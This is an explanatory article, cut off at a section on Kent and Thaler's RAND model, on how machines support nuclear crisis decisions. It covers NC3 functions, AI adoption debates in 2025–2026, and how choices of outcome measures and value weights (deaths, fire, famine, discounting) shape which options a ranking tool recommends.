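# Machine decision support in nuclear crisis decision-making

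## Nuclear crisis decisions and the machines that inform them

Machine decision support in a nuclear crisis is the use of computer systems to prepare assessments, forecasts and ranked options for a leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. These systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Many of them also serve conventional forces.

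*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, begins its history of machine decision support in the 1950s, when the air-defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data and track aircraft. By the 1970s, American satellites carried software that could distinguish a missile's hot exhaust from the background.

The main purpose of NC3 is deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect it to fail or lead to losses that outweigh the gains. For example, a government that would like to destroy its rival's missile bases holds back because the rival would retaliate from its submarines. Deterrence requires NC3 to ensure that forces can always carry out a genuine order and never fire without one. Hays calls this the "always/never rule."

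### From the sensor to the order

Hays describes how the American system would respond to a hypothetical Russian first strike after months of crisis in Europe, with cyberattacks on both sides and Russian mobile missiles leaving their bases. Infrared satellites would probably detect a launch first. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest flight paths, over the Arctic. American practice requires warning from independent types of sensor so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack, though Hays acknowledges that the satellite signal alone might be enough to wake the president.

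Officers assess the data in the first of a series of secure calls known as threat conferences. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference coordinates the response. These calls link the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The participants follow a script, which keeps the exchange short and leaves a record of decisions. The president can choose a plan that the military prepared in peacetime or an option that planners have adapted to the crisis, such as a limited strike on the attacker's forces.

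To order a strike, the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message and sends it by several radio and satellite routes at once. Crews check that the message is genuine, and two people must act together before a weapon can fire. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch, although bombers can still turn back.

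Confirming an attack, assembling the conference, choosing a response and carrying out the order must all fit inside the flight time of the incoming weapons. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. He does not divide that time among the stages, and the real division would vary with the attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that missiles will arrive in 25 minutes, and that confirming the attack takes 6 minutes, assembling the conference 4, and transmitting and carrying out an order 5. The leader then has 10 minutes to hear the options and choose. Software that confirmed the attack three minutes sooner would raise that to 13. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine and would arrive in 10 minutes, the same procedures would leave the leader no time to decide, because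 they take 15 minutes.

John Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some nuclear scenarios and only minutes in others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes the launch decision as the end of a long process that draws on many interdependent systems. Forecasts made over the weeks of a crisis therefore matter even when the final decision must be made in minutes, because they shape what the leader already believes about the adversary when the warning comes.

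How much a few minutes matter depends on when the leader is prepared to fire. Launch under attack means firing after warning of an attack but before the incoming weapons have destroyed one's own. For example, land-based missiles leave their silos while the enemy's warheads are still in flight. Second strike means retaliating with forces that survived the attack, such as a submarine that was at sea. A leader who is confident in a second strike can wait for better information. The United States deliberately keeps unclear which option it would choose. Definitions also vary. Hays uses "launch under attack" only for a response after the first detonations and calls a response to confirmed warning "launch on tactical warning". Anyone specifying a system has to state which is meant, because the two leave different amounts of time and rest on different evidence.

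### Where machines enter

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. Shanahan places them under command and control, the exercise of presidential authority, and treats NC3 as the means of carrying them out. But Saltini and colleagues list the same five under NC3 itself. The table pairs Shanahan's definitions with machine uses taken from Hays, Saltini and colleagues, and Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025).

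| Function | What it covers | Where a machine enters |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Software predicts equipment failures from past data |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Possible future tools would reorder target lists as intelligence arrives |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Software identifies launches and merges data from many sensors |
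| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Possible future tools would simulate an adversary's reactions and bring out options |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Possible future tools would route messages around jamming and damage |

The functions depend on one another. In the simplified sequence Saltini and colleagues set out, sensors report a launch, decision-support software combines the report with intelligence and estimates where the missile is going, and targeting software uses both results to reorder targets and response options. A mistake at the first step can therefore affect the options presented to the president. Shanahan calls this a cascading effect and adds that the people at the end of the chain may not know that AI played any part in what they are reading.

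### Detecting, forecasting, recommending and launching

When judging a particular machine, it helps to ask whether its output is a report of what has happened, an estimate of what will happen, advice on what to do, or the act itself.

Detection is the oldest of these roles. Mishra and Reiner describe how missile-warning software applies fixed rules to sensor data, identifies a launch and its trajectory, and passes the result to human operators for validation. Newer tools learn from examples. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. The software is meant to reduce false alarms. Agahi also notes that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether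 the launch is a threat. For example, a test flight and the first strike of a war can produce similar infrared readings.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, an American firm that sells prediction software to the US Air Force. The software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, proved accurate. That average is little guide to how well it would predict nuclear war, because an average over thousands of mixed predictions hides performance on rare events. A program that predicted every morning that no state would launch a nuclear weapon that day would have a perfect record since 1945 but would be useless as a warning. The magazine is concerned about "left of launch" operations, meaning cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes that stop a missile before it leaves the ground, because a forecast of an enemy launch is a reason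 to act first. It infers from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that such software is on its way into the nuclear arsenal.

To recommend an action, a machine needs a way to value outcomes as well as predict them. Hays suggests that AI could help operators model paths of escalation, simulate an adversary's reactions and notice options that are not obvious. Saltini and colleagues describe decision support as a means of weighing the risks and benefits of courses of action. The usual way to value outcomes is a utility function, a rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers. With invented numbers, a crisis that ends without nuclear use might get 100, one that ends after a single detonation 40, and a general nuclear war 0. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an option had a 90 per cent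 chance of ending the crisis without nuclear use and a 10 per cent chance of leading to general nuclear war, its expected value would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

A machine can also recommend an option without any such table of values that a person could inspect. A large language model is an AI model that is trained on text and answers written prompts. An officer might paste in the night's intelligence reports and ask for courses of action. The model may put one option first even though nobody has written down a utility function. Researchers have begun to use simulated crises to study which options such models recommend.

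The launching role has one well-known precedent, a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, so a person still took the last step.

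Decision-support systems use inputs from detection systems to make forecasts and recommend actions, including whether to launch. One product can combine several of these roles. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology-buying office, the Defense Innovation Unit, invited bids for software to merge video, radar, satellite imagery and intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for detection, the discovery of "predictive threat behaviors" and the attribution of events to particular actors. Results should appear with confidence scores within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two, and go both to human operators and directly to automated command systems. The notice does not place the project in nuclear command, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space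 and missile threats* (2026) treats it as missile defence. But nuclear-armed missiles would be among the threats the software detects, and a person who receives a scored alert two seconds after the data arrives has little means of checking the score in the moment.

### AI in nuclear command in 2025 and 2026

American officials have said they intend to adopt AI but have given few details. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting it in nuclear systems. He also promised to keep a human in the loop. Mishra and Reiner compare this with the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review, which did not mention AI. Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads the command, mentioned integrating AI alongside modernising NC3 when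 he opened its 2026 symposium, as Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports. In August 2026 he warned that AI may let adversaries speed up their targeting and shorten the time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

Pathfinder, which supports detection at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is the most concrete system on the public record. Mishra and Reiner write that it merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. They describe the AI now entering NC3 as narrow, meaning that each tool does one bounded task.

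Analysts disagree about how much further the United States has gone. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI has made its models available to researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories and that Anthropic has worked with the government, in secret, to evaluate a model's performance and risks in the nuclear domain. This is weak evidence, because the laboratories design and maintain weapons, and testing what a model knows about nuclear matters is very different from using it in a threat conference. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan himself quotes, unless he means something narrower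 than support tools. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, takes a position between these two, describing AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include rule-based warning software, which has been in place for decades.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, gave the most recent assessment of the Pentagon's priorities in June 2026. They told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". Work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continued, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This fits Shanahan's picture better than that of Saltini and colleagues. It is only partly reassuring, because Shanahan expects AI to reach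 nuclear decisions indirectly through intelligence analysis and planning. He considers that kind of integration "all but certain", and he regards language models outside NC3 as arguably a more immediate risk than anything inside it. For example, an analyst's summary drafted by a model for a conventional purpose can end up in a nuclear briefing without any indication that a model wrote it.

The public evidence on Russia is mostly historical. Saltini and colleagues describe a vast command system that dates from the Cold War, like the American one. Based on the precedent of Perimeter, Schwartz and Horowitz raise the possibility that Russia could automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. They do not report that Russia has done so with AI.

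China's system is simpler and has less old hardware to work around, so Saltini and colleagues expect new technology to be quicker to install there. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The same article quotes China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, on AI's move from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, though his remark was about warfare in general. China's official position on nuclear weapons, agreed with the United States in 2024, affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI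 and Stability?* (2026). This wording does not specify what machines may contribute to that decision.

Much of the information that would settle these questions is secret. The US military classifies both its rules for certifying NC3 equipment and official information about its alert levels, and the specifics of the AI companies' nuclear work are also classified. Outsiders can establish that machines detect launches, and they have good reason to think that AI shapes some of the intelligence behind nuclear planning. It is not publicly known whether any government has a tool that ranks nuclear options for its leader.

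Better sensors and forecasts cannot settle which option such a tool should rank first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one option would leave 70 per cent of a country's missiles intact and lead to ten million deaths, while another would leave 40 per cent intact and lead to two million. A system that ranks options by surviving missiles would put the first option higher, and one that ranks them by deaths would put the second higher, even though both use the same forecasts. Anyone told that one option is better therefore needs to know what standard the system used and who set it.

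## Choosing which outcomes to count

A tool that ranks nuclear options needs an outcome measure, a quantity that describes each option's result, such as deaths or surviving missiles. Governments have pursued several objectives at once. In 1961 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about adding options to the nuclear war plan. Their chairman, General Lemnitzer, replied in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* (1961) with a list of objectives: less destruction beyond what the attack's aims required, enough "residual power to impose our will upon the enemy" after the first exchange, and survival "as a free nation".

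These objectives can conflict. Firing most of the missiles at the enemy's bases may save American cities and so help the nation survive, but it uses up the residual power. A committee can write a memorandum without resolving that conflict, but someone must resolve it before a program can rank the options.

| Measure | What speaks for it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of destroying a target | Planners can calculate it and use it to compare weapons | Everything that happens away from the target |
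| Forces left after an exchange | Remaining weapons can deter further attacks and strengthen a bargaining position | The condition of the country they defend |
| Own deaths | A government's first duty is to protect its own people | Foreign deaths |
| Deaths on all sides | A death is a loss wherever it happens | Injury, displacement and the loss of institutions |
| Continuity of government | Someone must be able to order a ceasefire, negotiate and organise relief | Whether the people under that government survive |
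| Economic recovery | It shows whether survivors can feed and house themselves | The deaths themselves |
| Harm to third countries and the climate | It covers people who had no part in the war | The military result |

If a system uses several of these, someone must also decide how much of one is worth giving up for another.

### The probability of destroying a target

Military planners measure a strike by its damage expectancy, the probability that a weapon both reaches its target and damages it as intended. In its simplest form this is the product of two probabilities:

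damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

The US Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) gives this formula for a single weapon system attacking a single target. The guide covers targeting in general, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Targeting Terms for Engineers and Scientists* also includes damage expectancy among its terms.

In an invented example, a missile has a 70 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, an 80 per cent chance of destroying a command bunker. Its damage expectancy is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If two such missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.19, so the damage expectancy rises to 0.81. The Air Force guide describes the common mistake of combining the probabilities of damage first and multiplying by the probability of arrival afterwards, which would give (1 − 0.2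 × 0.2) × 0.7 = 0.67. That figure is right only if the two weapons arrive or fail to arrive together, like two bombs aboard the same aircraft.

High damage requirements use up weapons quickly. In 1964 the American war plan demanded 95 per cent damage to top-priority targets, according to a Joint Staff review published by the National Security Archive (2018). The Archive describes the plan as "overkill". Exceeding 95 per cent would take four of the invented missiles, twice as many as exceeding 80 per cent.

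Damage expectancy appeals to planners partly because specialists can study each part of it separately. The National Academies' *The Sensitivity of Strike Results to Preattack Planning Factors* breaks the calculation into the reliability of the weapon, the effectiveness of the defences and the probability of damage after arrival. Test flights can improve the estimate of reliability, and intelligence can improve the estimate of the defences. But the result measures only damage to the target. A 95 per cent chance of destroying a headquarters counts as a success even if the only person who could order the enemy's forces to stop firing is inside.

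### Assured destruction

McNamara's Pentagon also set goals for whole societies, two of which appear in a Defense Department paper at the National Security Archive. "Assured destruction" was the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies" even after a surprise attack on the United States. The other goal was to limit damage to America's own population and industry if war came anyway.

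Officials then put numbers on the first goal. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they decided that American forces had to be able to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry. Pentagon analysts estimated that retaliation with 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industrial capacity. With 200 warheads, the percentages rose to 21 and 72. The first hundred warheads therefore met the requirement for industry, but the second hundred were needed to meet the requirement for population. Warheads beyond 200 added little destruction for their cost.

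Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the office that made these estimates, called the criterion a "judgment" by the defence secretary that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Another declassified paper at the National Security Archive suggests a different level, 55 million people and more than two-thirds of industry, but acknowledges that nobody can give a precise answer. Analysts could estimate how many people a given number of warheads would kill, but they had no comparable way to work out how many deaths it takes to deter a government.

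The criterion helped officials decide how many weapons were enough. Using it in a crisis tool would be dangerous, because the tool would rank an option higher for killing more civilians, even though officials made the threat so that they would never have to carry it out.

### Deaths, government and recovery

A designer who scores outcomes by deaths still has to decide whose deaths count and whether more of them is worse. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), a preliminary table, has columns for the United States, Western Europe and the Soviet Union, but none for Eastern Europe, China or any neutral country. For a Soviet first strike on military and urban-industrial targets without warning, it lists 75 million American, 115 million West European and 65 million Soviet deaths. With 15 minutes' warning, the Western figures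 stay the same and the Soviet figure rises to 75 million. The warning makes no difference if only American deaths count, makes the outcome worse by ten million deaths if deaths on all sides count, and makes it better if the measure is damage to the enemy.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wanted people to distinguish between one terrible war and another. He argued in *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959) that a thermonuclear war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but still limited. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* contains a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which pairs American deaths with the years the economy would take to recover, from 2 million deaths and one year, through 20 million and ten years, to 160 million and a hundred years.

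A good argument for such a table is that a government that regards every nuclear war as equally final has no reason to build shelters, or to prefer the smaller war once fighting has begun. Likewise, a machine that gives every nuclear outcome the same value cannot help a leader stop after the first detonation. Kahn also knew that a death toll is an incomplete description, and *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) discusses genetic damage, post-war medical problems and long-term recuperation.

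The table's weakness is that it gives each number of dead a single recovery time. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that the course of a post-war economy is unpredictable. If output collapsed, the economy would support fewer people and more would die. The report judged that a failed Soviet recovery could kill as many people as the attack itself. The number of dead therefore depends on the recovery as well as affecting it, and nobody would know the final toll until years after the war.

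The Office of Technology Assessment expected the most serious obstacles to recovery to be organisational. People are reluctant to go to work if looters may empty their homes, and they need to be paid in something they can use. Paying them in ration cards would take a stronger government than the United States would probably have after a war. Recovery from two wars that each killed 20 million people could therefore differ greatly, depending on how much government was left. This is the best reason to count continuity of government as a separate outcome. Kahn's table also covers only one country, and he drew it up before scientists had studied how smoke from burning cities might affect harvests.

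### The fires that planners left out

Planners may also omit an outcome because they find it hard to calculate. The best-known example in nuclear planning is fire. A nuclear explosion damages a city through blast, a wave of high pressure, and through heat, which starts fires. The fires can destroy more than the blast and reach further, but they depend on the weather and on what there is to burn. American planners long considered fire too uncertain to predict, so they calculated only the blast damage and treated any fire damage as extra.

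*Whole World on Fire*, by the Stanford researcher Lynn Eden, attributes the omission of fire damage from targeting models to how organisations build knowledge. The military and its outside experts had learned to predict blast damage but had not developed the same ability for fire. They concentrated on blast and left out fire, and their routines then reinforced the inaccurate picture this gave them. By her analysis, the weapons could be two to five times as lethal as the models predicted. Planners nearly included fire in the early 1990s but ultimately did not.

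*Book Review on Fire*, a letter in Physics Today, describes how officials kept asking for another year of work even though the physicist Harold Brode had shown that a method for predicting fire damage worked well enough. It also quotes Vice Admiral Michael Colley, who said that "fire is gravy" because the attack was already so devastating. He has a point if the only question is whether the target will be destroyed, because fire adds little to the chance of destroying a bunker that blast is already 95 per cent certain to destroy.

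Even on that measure, the omission can lead planners to use too many weapons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that counting fire raises the missile's probability of damage from 80 to 95 per cent. Its damage expectancy becomes 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and three missiles, rather than four, are enough to pass 95 per cent. If the measure is deaths, the error is much more serious, because the model leaves out people who would burn or suffocate beyond the range of severe blast damage. A decision-support system that relies on a blast-only model will underestimate deaths, however well its software works.

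In a hostile review in Physics Today, *Whole World on Fire*, the reviewer read Eden's book as alleging a conspiracy to hide the truth. Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* that she argues "vigorously" against explaining the omission by organisational interests. A blast-effects analyst largely took her side in another letter to Physics Today. He recalled that surveyors of the atomic bombings were told to quantify blast damage, but that their reports also recorded the fire damage in detail. He had spent decades refining predictions of blast. His account supports Eden's explanation, since the evidence on fire was available and nobody put the same effort into using it.

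### Famine and climate

Official studies have covered even less of the harm far from the target. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the executive branch's studies of direct effects and found that they expressed results as population deaths and damage objectives. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that the Defense Department's existing assessments cover only "prompt military effects", such as blast and local fallout.

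The largest estimates of deaths come from a slower process. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where no rain would wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, cooling the surface and causing crops to fail. A severe case is called "nuclear winter." In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists put six amounts of soot into a climate model. They used the resulting changes in temperature, rainfall and sunlight to simulate harvests and fish catches, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war. The table gives three of their cases.

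| War | Weapons on urban targets | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and other major powers | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

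In these cases, famine threatens between nine and fifteen times as many people as the weapons kill directly, many of them far from the fighting. In the larger war between India and Pakistan, available calories fall by 86 per cent in the United States and 84 per cent in China if trade stops and farmers keep feeding their animals as usual. They fall by only about 20 per cent in India and Pakistan, but that estimate leaves out the destruction of farms, roads and ports in the countries at war.

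The totals depend heavily on how people respond. The scientists assumed that countries would stop trading food and would use up their stores in the first year. They did not allow for hardier crops, greenhouses or unconventional foods, any of which could reduce the toll. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, extra ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination, which could raise it. A war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could leave 2.5 billion people without food. After the same war, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, though the scientists think equal sharing unlikely.

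The amount of soot is also in dispute. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, traces the effects of detonations through fire, soot, climate, crops and society. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates at every step and is relatively large for the fires and their emissions, and for the effects on society, where human behaviour matters most. It ran no models of its own, and its terms of reference excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. The largest has fewer than half the weapons in the 2022 team's worst case. When the committee presented its report, it urged researchers to concentrate on the "realm of possible outcomes" rather than extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

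Ross reports broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet. Scientists disagree about whether that much soot would get there. Those at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the American weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross attributes much of this division to their institutions' interests. Those interests may explain who holds which view, but they do not settle how high the smoke from a burning modern city would rise.

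A United Nations panel is now working on the same questions. The General Assembly established it in December 2024 to examine effects from the local to the planetary scale, over days to decades, and unlike the American study it covers radiation. The panel will report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Japan Times reported on the first meeting of its 21 experts in September 2025. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes their consultation with governments, scientists and campaigners in New York in April 2026, and UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists a session in Geneva for September 2026. Masao Tomonaga, a Nagasaki survivor who helps lead the panel, said at the first meeting that he hoped it would show that nuclear war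 "would annihilate the human race". The 2022 estimates do not go that far, since even their worst case leaves food for more than a billion people.

A designer has to decide how to treat famine before this dispute is settled. Leaving famine out of a death toll gives the same total as counting zero famine deaths, and even the cautious National Academies committee expected severe environmental harm. A range of famine deaths would represent the evidence better than zero.

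### Two options under different measures

Suppose a system compares two responses to an attack. Option A strikes more of the enemy's missile bases, including some near cities, so fewer missiles reach the leader's own country but more cities burn. Option B avoids targets near cities. The numbers in the table are invented, and the worldwide figures include the country's own dead.

| Measure | Option A | Option B | Ranked first |
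|---|---|---|---|
| Intended targets destroyed | 95 per cent | 80 per cent | A |
| Own prompt deaths | 15 million | 18 million | A |
| Own deaths within two years | 90 million | 50 million | B |
| Deaths worldwide within two years | 2 billion | 600 million | B |

A system that counts only prompt deaths at home recommends option A, which saves 3 million of the country's own people at first but leads to 1.4 billion more deaths worldwide. Over two years, famine at home makes option A worse for the country itself, so even a leader who doesn't care about foreigners has reason to prefer option B.

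Uncertainty about the totals may not change this ranking. If the estimate for option B is right, option A would rank above it only if option A's true worldwide toll were below 30 per cent of its estimate. An error that doubled or halved both totals would not change the order. The ranking would be in doubt if very little soot reached the stratosphere under either option, because most of the difference between them comes from famine.

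A reviewer can check a real system for badly chosen measures. If the leader's goal is to end the war with the country intact but the screen shows the percentage of targets destroyed, the system has replaced the goal with something easier to count. A death count that stops after a few days leaves out famine and failed recovery. The reviewer also needs to check which populations are included, because a neutral country missing from the table adds no deaths to the total even if its harvest fails. The reviewer can fill in missing entries with low and high estimates and run the ranking again. If the top option changes, the leader needs to see both rankings and why they differ.

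## Deciding how much each outcome matters

Someone must decide how much each outcome is worth before the outcomes can be ranked. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, separate this step from forecasting by dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. In a nuclear crisis, a satellite's infrared readings are data. An estimate from those readings that six missiles are heading for an air base is a prediction, because it fills in information the readings do not contain. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how many deaths a government would accept to keep an ally, and action means carrying out the choice.

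Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes judgement more valuable. As people make more predictions, someone has to decide how much the possible results of each one matter. Goldfarb and Lindsay call defining the utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, the "consummate act of judgment" in military command. Given enough good data, a computer may find the best option under a utility function more reliably than a person could, but it does not understand why the result matters.

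This argument gives good reason to expect that leaders will need more judgement, but no reason to expect that they will have more. If software presents twelve options where an officer used to present three, and the leader still has ten minutes, that leaves 50 seconds for each option. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) acknowledge that AI depends on clear judgement and good data, which may not be available in war.

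### Can leaders decide in advance?

A commander can state a judgement in advance if they can define precisely when each action should be taken. They can then decide once for many cases, and machines can apply the decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to a clear treatment but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient. They sort military tasks by how much data exists and how difficult the judgement is.

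| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon fires at the wrong target |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

A decision on nuclear use belongs in the bottom right corner because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Writing down a utility function defines a difficult judgement but adds no data, so it moves the decision into the top right corner, where a machine pursues a precise goal using poor predictions.

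There are still good reasons to settle some values early. A leader with ten minutes has no time to work out how much a foreign life is worth, and stress and bias may also distort the answer. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), the political psychologist Rose McDermott discussed four biases that can affect leaders in a nuclear crisis, including the prominence effect, in which the most prominent consideration settles a choice that ought to involve a trade-off. For example, a president preoccupied with looking strong might give almost no thought to civilian deaths. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, raised the possibility that leaders would reach a first strike more through desperation and fatalism than through calculation. A leader in that state may choose values he would have rejected a week earlier.

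The stakes of a crisis change over time. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, suggests that the chipmaker TSMC might make Taiwan more important to the United States as AI becomes a source of military power. A weight that officials gave Taiwan twenty years ago would not reflect this. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if a machine solves one problem well, an enemy will change the problem. For example, the enemy might demand that an ally leave the alliance when officials have assigned a value only to the loss of the ally's territory.

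It is probably best to set some values in peacetime and leave others to the leader during the crisis. A government can decide in advance whether the deaths of neutral civilians count, because the answer does not depend on the latest intelligence. How bad a particular concession would be depends on the crisis, so the leader needs to be able to change that value.

### The questions a specifier cannot avoid

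Anyone who specifies a tool for ranking options has to say whose survival it should protect. "National survival" could mean that the leader lives, that the ruling party stays in power, that the state keeps its institutions or that most of the population survives. In a hypothetical case, a government that fires at once from its bunkers has a 95 per cent chance of staying in power, but 30 million of its citizens die. If it negotiates from the capital, it has a 70 per cent chance of staying in power and 5 million die. The tool would rank firing first if it were designed to keep the government in power, but negotiating first if it were designed to protect the population.

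The deaths of foreigners need a weight too. If an option would save 2 million citizens but kill 40 million people in neutral countries, a tool that counts only deaths will reject it when a death in a neutral country has more than one-twentieth the weight of a citizen's. Enemy civilians are a harder case because the specifier must first choose whether their deaths count as a loss or, as under the assured-destruction criterion, as an achievement.

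Economists often discount future costs, giving a cost less weight the later it falls. At an illustrative rate of 3 per cent a year, a death 50 years from now counts for 23 per cent of a death today, and a death a century from now for 5 per cent. A programmer who borrows such a rate from an economic model has therefore decided to give radiation deaths among today's grandchildren much less weight than immediate deaths.

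If an option could lead to human extinction, the choice of whom to count can outweigh everything else. An extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected lives lost if only the 8 billion people now alive count, but a million if a trillion possible future people count equally. Counting future people could therefore let a small and very uncertain probability determine how the options rank.

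The tool also needs a measure of how bad defeat and the loss of allies would be. If it counts only deaths, it will usually recommend giving in, because conceding territory rarely kills as many people as a nuclear war. It will never recommend stopping if it treats any defeat as equal to annihilation. Lindsay treats deciding "what is worth killing and dying for", and how much risk to accept when threatening an opponent, as the highest level of strategic judgement. He starts from a standard model in which two states bargain over something both want and can go to war if they fail to agree. A state can try to gain power, reduce its losses from war, win more influence or reduce uncertainty, but it cannot do all of these to the same degree. A state that wants more influence will probably have to accept a greater risk of war. The model takes preferences as given, so it cannot be used to decide which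 aim a state should prefer.

### Who answers them now

In the United States, the president issues broad guidance on nuclear use. The defence secretary and military planners turn it into targets and levels of damage, and military lawyers review the plans. Contractors write the software, and AI companies train the general models that some of it may use. Any of them can decide how much an outcome matters, sometimes without realising it.

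McNamara set the assured-destruction criterion openly, as a senior official, but value judgements built into software are harder to see. Suppose a contractor sets a warning program to alert officers whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 10 per cent. That threshold makes sense only if missing a real attack is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, because at 10 per cent an alert is nine times as likely to be false as real. The contractor may have chosen the threshold because it worked well in tests, but it still implies a judgement about the relative harm of the two errors.

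General AI models make the source of the values even harder to trace. The essay *AI In The Line Of Fire* asks whose values a military model reflects when developers build new models on top of older ones, and whether the operator or the developer is responsible for what follows from the model's advice. A company that trains an assistant to avoid endorsing violence may influence how the assistant ranks military options, even if nobody at the company was thinking about nuclear weapons.

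### Kent and Thaler's first-strike stability

One published nuclear model has an explicit central weight. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler developed it at RAND to assess whether the American and Soviet arsenals gave either side a reason to attack first. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989) presents the model as a "logical and transparent methodology". Kent explains how it works in his RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008).

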